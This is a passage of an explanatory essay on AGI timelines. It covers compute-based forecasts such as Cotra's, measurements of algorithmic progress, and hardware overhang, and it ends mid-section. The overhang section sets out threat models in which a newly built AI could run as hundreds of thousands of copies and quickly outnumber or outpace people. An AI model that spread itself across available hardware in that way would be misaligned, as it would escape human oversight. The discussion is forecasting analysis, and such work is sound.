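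But a 2010 experiment suggests that slow hardware had made the old method look worse than it was. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained plain networks with several large layers to read handwritten digits, using ordinary backpropagation, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards to speed up training. They got a record error rate of 0.35 per cent without the 2006 technique for preparing the layers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, says that many other designs proposed decades earlier also became competitive only when researchers had more computing power.

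Most of the improvements to deep networks were simple, such as better starting values for the parameters. A clever person could have thought of them in 1990. But training runs would have taken years, so that person would have struggled to find out which of a hundred simple changes mattered.

### Could an insight replace the computing?

Deutsch thinks that no amount of training will produce the missing idea. He argues (2019) that Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising beliefs in light of evidence, can only adjust or choose among guesses that somebody has already made, and that new guesses require creativity. In principle, updating would be enough if one listed every possible guess in advance, as Hutter's AIXI does with programs. That list is far too long to use, so creativity may largely consist of reaching good guesses without going through all the bad ones.

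Yudkowsky also believes that knowledge can replace computing power, but only by degrees. He asks what researchers in 1960 could have done with a computer of unlimited speed. They knew so little about minds that their quickest route to AGI might have been to re-run evolution, which would have taken about 10^43 operations. Backpropagation finds good programs much more efficiently, and he thinks it has cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries should bring it closer to what one brain uses.

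In his view, the amount of hardware AGI requires falls as knowledge grows, while the amount people have increases. AGI arrives when people have as much as it requires. More hardware therefore brings AGI sooner, because people can build it with less understanding. His guess about a home computer from 1995 applies to the end of this process, when people would know as much as a textbook from the future could teach them.

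### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate when the two lines would cross. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning a model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most readers have treated this as a forecast of AGI, which isn't quite the same thing.

As Epoch AI explains, she first estimated how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods. She could not measure this directly, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

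| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Time on 100,000 B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain growing to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 1.6 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 16,000 years |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 160,000 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 5 million years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 1.6 billion years |
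| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 16 trillion years |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing per second of experience as a brain and has as many parameters as a present network of that kind would have. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This might be a second or so for a model that predicts the next word, but years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years, and the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty.

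She then estimated when somebody could afford the training. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would rise to at most 1 per cent of the largest country's economy. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8 per cent that somebody could afford the training by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

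Cotra regarded the forecast as an estimate for one fairly brute-force route. She expected it to be too pessimistic about later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thinks we can't use comparisons with biology to estimate when AGI will arrive. He observes that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The first AGI will use electricity very differently from a brain, and he expects it to use computation very differently too.

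The comparison is a little unfair, since computation is more closely connected than electricity to what a program can do. His stronger objection is that new methods do more than reduce the computing that old ones need. If progress since 2006 had only halved the computing required at regular intervals, he argues, then researchers with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021. He doesn't believe they could. Many of the methods of 2006 would have gained almost nothing from fifty times as much computing, so the difference can't be expressed as a multiple of computing power.

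He also doubted that scaling would be enough. He guessed that the GPT design, enlarged to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he expected of a GPT-4. The essay is an imaginary conversation, and his opponents in it ask how he knows that the calculation's date is too late if the calculation doesn't even set a rough upper limit. He concedes some of this, and separates his view that the method is uninformative from his own expectation that AGI will come sooner than 2050.

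### How the forecast has fared

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He judged that Cotra was right about AI improving through ever larger training runs, and fairly close on spending and the price of computing. In his view, her main mistake was to assume that better methods would make each operation about 30 per cent more useful each year, while later estimates put the gain at about 200 per cent. Cotra wrote when she made the forecast that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model, and had based it mostly on one study of image recognition.

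Overall, Cotra expected effective compute, which counts both the number of operations and how well the methods use them, to grow 3.6-fold a year. The later estimate is 10.7-fold. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If AGI needs a training run equivalent to 10^35 FLOP, getting there from GPT-3 would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than the slower rate would suggest, partly because she expected spending growth to slow. When John Crox put the newer numbers into a successor of her model in 2025, it gave a date of about 2030.

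Alexander considers this a success for the method, since correcting two inputs brings the forecast into line with what many informed people now expect. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because those people may also be wrong and nobody can check the estimate of how much computing power AGI needs until somebody builds it.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. Alexander finds that the change of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened so far, and that progress has remained smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky's guess about GPT models is harder to judge. Language models are now far better than GPT-4, but developers also changed the training, adding practice on problems with checkable answers and letting the models write out long chains of reasoning. Both additions were new ideas, and both use much more computing.

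### Is learning a mind from data intractable?

Some researchers argue that even the largest computers can't find the program by learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present this as a theorem. They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people would respond to them. She must find a program of limited length that responds suitably to new situations somewhat more often than chance. They prove that no efficient method can do this in general, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard. They conclude that any AI systems people create in the short run are "at best decoys".

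Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a gap in the proof. The argument is supposed to be about human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Some of those patterns are hopeless to learn. The earlier puzzle about the 50 secret positions in a string of digits is probably one of them if the learner sees only random strings with their answers. A method that fails on such puzzles may still learn how people talk and reason, because human behaviour is not an arbitrary pattern.

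To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that this particular pattern is hard for the learning methods engineers use. Guerzhoy sees fundamental barriers to doing so. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Like most worst-case results, the theorem therefore leaves open how much computation it would take to find the program.

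### What the models of 2025 and 2026 show

Deutsch predicted that training a program to meet testable objectives would improve it without making it general. The strongest evidence against him is the range of work that models trained this way can now do.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on 24-hour tasks. At the time, the best model managed about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, though the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few long tasks. Cotra then raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. On very precisely specified projects, such as writing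 a web browser, AI agents had already done work that would take a person weeks or months.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again.

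None of this establishes that scaling will reach AGI. In early 2026 Cotra still thought AI systems were worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, and Deutsch considers creativity the decisive ability. But models trained to meet testable objectives have steadily become useful for more kinds of intellectual work, without anyone first explaining how people do that work.

Deutsch answers that performance on tasks is the wrong thing to look at. In his reply to Altman, quoted by The Decoder, he said that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, whereas turning a prompt into output is mechanical. In his view, science likewise starts with seeing a problem and guessing at explanations, rather than extracting theories from data. Van Rooij and colleagues would add that a system can be a very convincing decoy for human thinking.

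This answer matters only if some intellectual work requires choosing one's own motivations, because intellectual work is all an AGI has to do. Some of it may, since a scientist has to decide which problems are worth years of effort. But training towards a fixed objective could produce a mind that makes such choices. Natural selection, which favoured whatever left more descendants, produced people who choose to study quantum gravity.

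## How much of AI's progress has come from better software?

One way to measure software's contribution is to run new programs on old machines. The hardware stays the same, so any improvement comes from the program. Chess suits this test well because chess programs have been rated for decades.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, reports a test of Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016. To simulate older computers, the experimenter capped the number of positions Stockfish could examine before each move. This has much the same effect as a slower processor, because a chess program plays better the more positions it can examine. Stockfish played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs with known ratings. The experimenter then used published speed tests of old processors to estimate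 when an ordinary computer could have examined as many positions as the cap allowed in tournament time.

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead can expect to score about 64 per cent. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 at 2019 computer speeds. When slowed to 68 million instructions a second, it fell to 2,850, Garry Kasparov's level. Intel's 100-megahertz 486 processor, released in 1994, runs about 70 million instructions a second. A 1994 desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could therefore have matched Kasparov, then world champion, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

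Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, and it examined 200 million positions a second. A 75-megahertz Pentium, a desktop processor from about the same time as the 486, examines about 6,200 a second when it runs Stockfish 8. So better software cut the number of positions a computer needs to examine each second to play championship chess by a factor of roughly 30,000.

McCarthy was right that Deep Blue did far more work than the task required, though he had in mind a reduction by a factor of many millions. Stockfish doesn't use the human method he hoped for. It still searches thousands of positions a second, but it skips many more unpromising moves than Deep Blue did. Stockfish needs little hardware to run, but developing it took a lot, because its developers test each proposed change over thousands of games on computers lent by volunteers.

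Deep Blue was an unusual machine, and comparing Stockfish 8 with the best desktop programs of each year gives a smaller gap. At its widest, that gap was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. It shrinks on the even slower 386 computers of the 1980s, because a very slow machine can't do much with any program. The test may also slightly overstate how well the old machines would have played, since the experimenter slowed the processor but didn't reduce the memory.

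Neural networks do worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a program that judges positions with a neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a simulated 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 matched that with half the computation. Larger networks might not fit in an old computer's memory.

Even in chess, doubling the computation is not always worth the same amount of software improvement. When another program, Houdini 3, examined 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, it gained about 300 points. Going from 2 million to 4 million gained it only about 80. The credit that faster hardware gets therefore depends on how many positions the program could already examine.

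### Beyond chess

The most famous figure for progress in software comes from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers. It describes a production-planning problem, in which a computer has to find the best plan within many limits. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, about 43 million times faster. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. The new processors alone would have cut the time to a month, and the new algorithms alone to about 17 hours.

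This example is probably not typical. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming, a closely related problem, drew attention because it had improved so much, and that other optimisation problems improved less consistently. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined more than a hundred families of algorithms and found that nearly half had barely improved, while about one in seven had improved far more than hardware.

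In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Grace (2013) studied chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, two kinds of logic and planning problems, and some machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Counted in doublings, this means that while hardware became 1,000 times faster, algorithms added a further factor of about 30 to 1,000. The improvements mostly came in small steps and were fairly smooth over time.

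Grace finished her study just as deep neural networks were taking over, so it says little about the methods behind current AI.

### How to measure software in machine learning

For a problem such as sorting a list, researchers can compare methods by counting the steps each takes to finish. Machine learning has no clear finishing point, because a model can always be slightly better or worse. Researchers therefore choose a score on some test and compare how much training compute a model needed to reach it in different years. If the compute needed falls from 10^22 FLOP to 10^21, the methods have become ten times as efficient.

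In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this for image recognition. Training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. On the same two gaming cards, 2019 methods would have cut AlexNet's six days of training to a little over three hours. Over those seven years, hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become about 11 times faster.

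Language models are harder to compare, because developers rarely retrain an old one with new methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues collected hundreds of published models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its number of parameters, the amount of text it was trained on and its date. They treated the effect of the date as the effect of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about threefold a year, or by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Alexander used the same yearly rate when he corrected Cotra's forecast.

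The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected that they don't. If the developers with the most hardware also have the best methods, the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other, and the true rate could be much lower or higher than threefold.

### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Ho collected the newer figures in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A 2025 study by Ho and other colleagues found a sixfold gain a year with its main method, and tenfold and twentyfold gains with two others. Whitfill and two colleagues found a threefold gain a year.

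Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, gives the highest figure. For each score, he found the least training compute any model had used so far to reach it, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. When he weighted the scores by his own judgement, the minimum fell about 60-fold a year. The median across scores was 16-fold.

Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. He calls the evidence shoddy. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a test stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. With so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would be 5^12, or 244 million,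 times as efficient after a year.

A simpler comparison supports a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI estimates that better software brings a two- to fivefold gain each year.

Some of the estimates agree closely but measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that all imply the cost halves every six to eight months. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and better algorithms accounted for about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. But developers can make a model cheaper to run by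 training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute, so running prices and training compute need not fall at the same rate.

### Better data and borrowed hardware

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from better data. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now select and rewrite their text carefully, and add text generated by other models to teach particular skills.

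Better training data counts as software, since anyone can copy a dataset. But some of the gain depends on hardware that the usual measure doesn't count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT and used 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent doesn't include the compute needed to train BERT first.

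Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, also shift some of the computation from training to answering. Ho and a colleague estimated that on some tests, the switch to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, but each answer takes much more compute to produce.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7. But the improvements overlapped, and their combined gain was only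 a factor of 7.9.

The researchers found much more of the gain when they varied the models' size. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier tokens. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that an LSTM would need 77 times as much compute at 2017 training budgets and several hundred times as much at 2023 budgets.

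The other gain that grew with scale came from a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Both rules work about equally well for small models, but by 2023 the newer one gave a 3.7-fold gain.

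Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Counted in doublings, 88 per cent of it came from transformers and the new rule for dividing compute. For a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over the same length of time.

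A made-up example shows why software can't take all the credit for such a method:

- With 10^18 FLOP, the new method does as well as the old one does with 10^18.
- With 10^22 FLOP, the new method does as well as the old one would with 10^24.

A developer who goes from the old method with 10^18 FLOP to the new one with 10^22 gains a factor of a million. Hardware accounts for a factor of 10,000, and the remaining factor of 100 is usually credited to software. But the new method would have been no better than the old one on the old hardware, so that factor of 100 depends on both the software and the hardware.

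Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if training budgets grow every year, researchers who compare each new model with an old method can mistake this single invention's growing advantage for a steady supply of new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As training budgets grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs increases by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

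Researchers usually assume that *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is a model's capability, *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* for the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to the level of the available compute. If *A* is 1,000 and *T* is 100, then *C* is 10,000. Raising *A* to a million leaves *C* at 10,000, while doubling *T* to 200 raises *C* to 40,000.

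That model is deliberately extreme, and the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected training budgets to keep growing, so they had good reason to work on methods that work well at large scale.

Some theoretical advances matter only for very large inputs. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result describes how the number of operations grows with *n* and ignores constant factors, so it doesn't by itself speed up multiplication of the matrices AI uses, which usually have thousands of rows.

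The case for scale-dependent gains rests on small experiments. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their 2023 figures extend the LSTM trend by about five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope, or better settings for the LSTMs, would change those figures a lot. Ho also points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. He still thinks scale accounts for an important part of the measured progress, and that nearly all earlier estimates missed this.

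### Software's share

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Combining this with an estimate of software progress gives software's share of the total growth, measured in doublings. If software also improved 4.1-fold a year, its share would be half.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate of software progress, a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the model's size stay the same.

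| Estimate | Software gain per year | Software's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 56% |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 62% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 74% |

The lowest estimate leaves out better data, and the higher ones probably include gains that needed larger computers. About half is a reasonable summary of software's share, though part of that share came from hardware and software together.

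Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year mostly because developers spent more money, since chips improve much more slowly than that. Cotra assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, which Alexander judged fairly close. Even by the lowest estimate in the table, software improved faster than hardware for a developer with a fixed budget.

### Frontier performance on one gaming card

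Something like the chess test is possible with trained language models, because anyone can try a new model on an old graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best ones that fit on a single gaming card. Models running on an RTX 5090 could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about 12 months in a ranking based on which answers users prefer. If each parameter takes about half a byte, the card's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters and leave room for a short conversation.

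Newer results show a similar lag. In April, eight months after GPT-5 came out, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting.

Later that month Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a compressed copy takes up 15 gigabytes and typically loses one to three points. It therefore fits on an RTX 4090, the 24-gigabyte card in Byrnes's forecast, and should still score slightly above GPT-5's medium setting. Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090 in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the card was on sale for three and a half years before anyone had a model of this quality that could run on it.

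*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* makes the same comparison for the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model it could run at a usable speed scored 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes over those two years. It became about 50 per cent faster, but that mainly affects how quickly a model generates text.

By this standard, earlier models used their hardware wastefully. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 31 per cent for that version of GPT-4, and users liked its answers about as much. If the GPT-4 figure is right, Gemma had about one sixty-seventh as many parameters.

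Small models still lag in factual knowledge, though. On a test that penalises made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, while GPT-5 at its medium setting scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes this to size, since a model with fewer parameters can recall fewer facts. This is relevant to the disagreement between Byrnes and Cannell about how much memory a mind needs, because reasoning seems to need surprisingly little memory, while broad knowledge needs more unless the model can look facts up.

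The lag may also be longer than these scores suggest, because developers can tune small models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December, but it includes models far too large to run on a gaming card.

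The graphics card that runs one of these models is still far too slow to train it. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an RTX 5090 about 1,500 years. Many small models also learned from the answers of larger ones, which took large computers to train.

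## What is a hardware overhang, and how large could it be?

A hardware overhang is usually defined, as in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners of those computers switch them to the new software, the world goes from having no such systems to having a great many almost at once. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale when Alibaba released a model of GPT-5's standard that fits on an RTX 4090, and people who already owned the card could use it the same day.

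In the opposite case, the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive. AI Impacts expects that the first powerful system would then be very expensive, and so would stay rare. Suppose the only AGI program anyone could write simulated the electrical state of every part of every neuron, which would need about fifty data centres with 100,000 B200 chips each. A government might pay for one such simulation, but a second would cost about as much.

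### Where the idea came from

The engineer J. Storrs Hall used the word "overhang" in the late 2000s, in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*. He asked whether AI would arrive slowly, at the pace of processor improvements, or whether somebody would discover its "secret sauce" when computers able to run a human-level mind were already cheap. He guessed that such a mind needs 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. Graphics processors of that speed then cost $25,000 to $250,000, and he expected the price to fall to a few thousand dollars at most by 2020. He was about right, since Nvidia's RTX 3090 cost $1,500 that year and did 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He expected the software by 2029 at the latest.

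Hall also pointed out that anyone worried about an overhang should look at the lowest plausible estimate of the hardware a mind needs. A high estimate indicates when hardware will almost certainly be good enough, but an overhang could begin long before then.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the organisation now called MIRI, wrote about a "computing overhang". They argued that if the software proved very hard to find, AIs could spread across the hardware already built by the time it was found, and soon outnumber people. Bostrom made the term "hardware overhang" widely known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He gave an overhang as one reason AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it, because nobody would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

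### One name for several gaps

The term has since acquired other meanings. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum user reports asking friends what it meant and getting different answers. The post and the comments under it describe at least four gaps:

- between the hardware that exists and the hardware an AGI would need if people had the right software
- between the largest training runs so far and the largest that somebody could quickly arrange
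- between the hardware that trains a system and the hardware that runs one copy of it
- between what the first AGI gets out of its hardware and what better software would get out of the same hardware

Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether there is an overhang. One might say there is because a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of its newest model, while the other says there isn't because no developer could afford a training run a thousand times larger than the last one.

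Most of the friends who agreed with each other took "hardware overhang" to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The forum user considers this definition useless, because a human-level AI would need very little hardware with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim depends entirely on which methods you imagine. A commenter replied that it is still important to ask whether we are a few easily found insights away from an AGI that needs much less computing than today's largest training runs. That seems right, though it means nobody can measure this kind of overhang by counting chips.

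### Why a late arrival would be more abrupt

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg connected overhang to the timing of AGI. They started from a forecast that Moravec and others had made in various forms. It held that computers as powerful as a brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would probably follow within another two, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers doubted that the software would follow so soon, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would happen if the critics were right.

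Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can do more with more hardware, because its owners can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, somebody will build the first AGI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. There will be little computing power left for copies, so the AI's total power will grow only as fast as people add hardware.
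3. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the program.
4. The longer the search takes, the more hardware will be waiting at the end of it.
5. So a late AGI will arrive more abruptly than an early one.

Suppose the largest affordable computer could first run one human-level mind in 2020, and its speed doubles every two years. If somebody finds the program in 2020, the computer can run one copy at first and two by 2022. If the search lasts until 2030, the computer can run 32 copies on the first day, and if the search lasts until 2040, about 1,000.

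Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early, fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and smooth. This would apply to Deutsch's position too. If AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough that is still decades away, an enormous amount of hardware could be ready to run it.

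Sandberg himself thought software was probably the bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that some discoveries can't be hurried, and that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. He wrote this two years before AlexNet, and neural networks have since gained far more from hardware than his examples suggested.

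The argument also assumes that people will keep buying better hardware even if AGI doesn't arrive. This was a safe assumption in 2010, when games, phones and websites drove most of the demand for new chips. AI now accounts for a large part of the chip industry's growth, so a long run of disappointing AI results could slow hardware growth too.

It also assumes that the AGI will arrive suddenly. If weaker programs are already useful, people will fill the available hardware with them, and the AGI will replace systems that are nearly as good. The change will then be smaller than if the hardware had been idle.

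Sandberg's doubts about large research teams may also apply to copies of an AGI. If ten times as many people can't do ten years' work in one, ten times as many copies may not be able to either. Running each copy ten times faster would avoid some of the problem, but the copies would still have to wait for experimental results.

Step 2 has a different weakness. It assumes that building an AGI takes no more computing power than running one. That would be true if programmers wrote the AGI by hand. But a system that learns from data takes far more computing power to train than to run, so its developers will have enough hardware to run many copies even if it arrives early.

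### How many copies could the training machines run?

Let *N* be the number of parameters in a model and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. As in the earlier examples, running the model takes about 2*N* operations per token and training takes three times as many, so the whole training run takes about 6*ND* operations.

If training lasts *T* seconds, the machines must do 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Afterwards, the developer can use the same machines to run the model. Dividing their speed by the cost of a token gives the number of tokens they can process each second:

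(6*ND*/*T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*/*T*

The number of parameters cancels out because a model twice as large takes twice as much computation to run, but also needs twice as many machines to train in the same time.

If *D* is 2 × 10^13 tokens and *T* is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the machines can process about 7 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 700,000 copies at ten tokens a second each, roughly three times as fast as a person talks. The copies could run around the clock, for as many hours in total as 2.9 million people work in 40-hour weeks.

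Training a model faster takes more machines, which can then run more copies of it. In the earlier example, 10,000 processors trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in a week. Those processors could run about 5 million copies, each generating ten tokens a second.

So when an AGI of this kind first exists, its developers will already own enough hardware to run a great many copies, even if they started training as soon as they could afford to. By contrast, the 32 copies in the example above required a ten-year wait.

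### What changes the number?

The formula counts only arithmetic, but memory often slows a model down more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The chips can read the parameters once for many conversations, but for every token they must also read a separate stored record of that conversation so far. This record grows with the conversation and is about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens.

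All the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on whether each request came with a long text or a short one. Epoch AI also compared its calculations with measurements of real systems, and estimated that these systems reach about 65 per cent of the chips' rated speed for arithmetic and only 30 per cent for moving data. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that long sessions can force operators to move parts of the record out of the chip's fast memory.

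Agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, also process far more text than they produce. A typical coding request has about 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If the machines had to process all the input from scratch, only one in 26 of the tokens they handled would be output, and the number of copies would fall from 700,000 to about 27,000. In practice, the machines can reuse much of their earlier processing, so the drop is smaller.

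Long reasoning has a similar effect. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, a copy that delivers ten answer tokens a second has to write 100 tokens a second in total. The same machines could then run only 70,000 copies.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked, increases the computation needed for training. If *C* is the total number of training operations, the machines can process *C*/(2*NT*) tokens a second. Suppose reinforcement learning doubles *C*. The number of copies the machines can run also doubles if the developer buys twice as many machines to finish in the same time, but it stays the same if the original machines run for twice as long.

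Idle time can raise or lower the number. Chips that sit idle at night for lack of customers produce less than the formula suggests. But agents also wait, perhaps for a web page to load or a colleague to reply, and a chip can run other agents in the meantime.

Some techniques raise the number of copies that can run. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total output by 60 to 100 per cent. A developer could also train a smaller model to imitate the AGI and run more copies of the smaller model.

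The figure of 700,000 could easily be ten times too high or too low, but even 70,000 copies of a first-rate researcher would be a very large organisation.

### How many minds could existing chips run?

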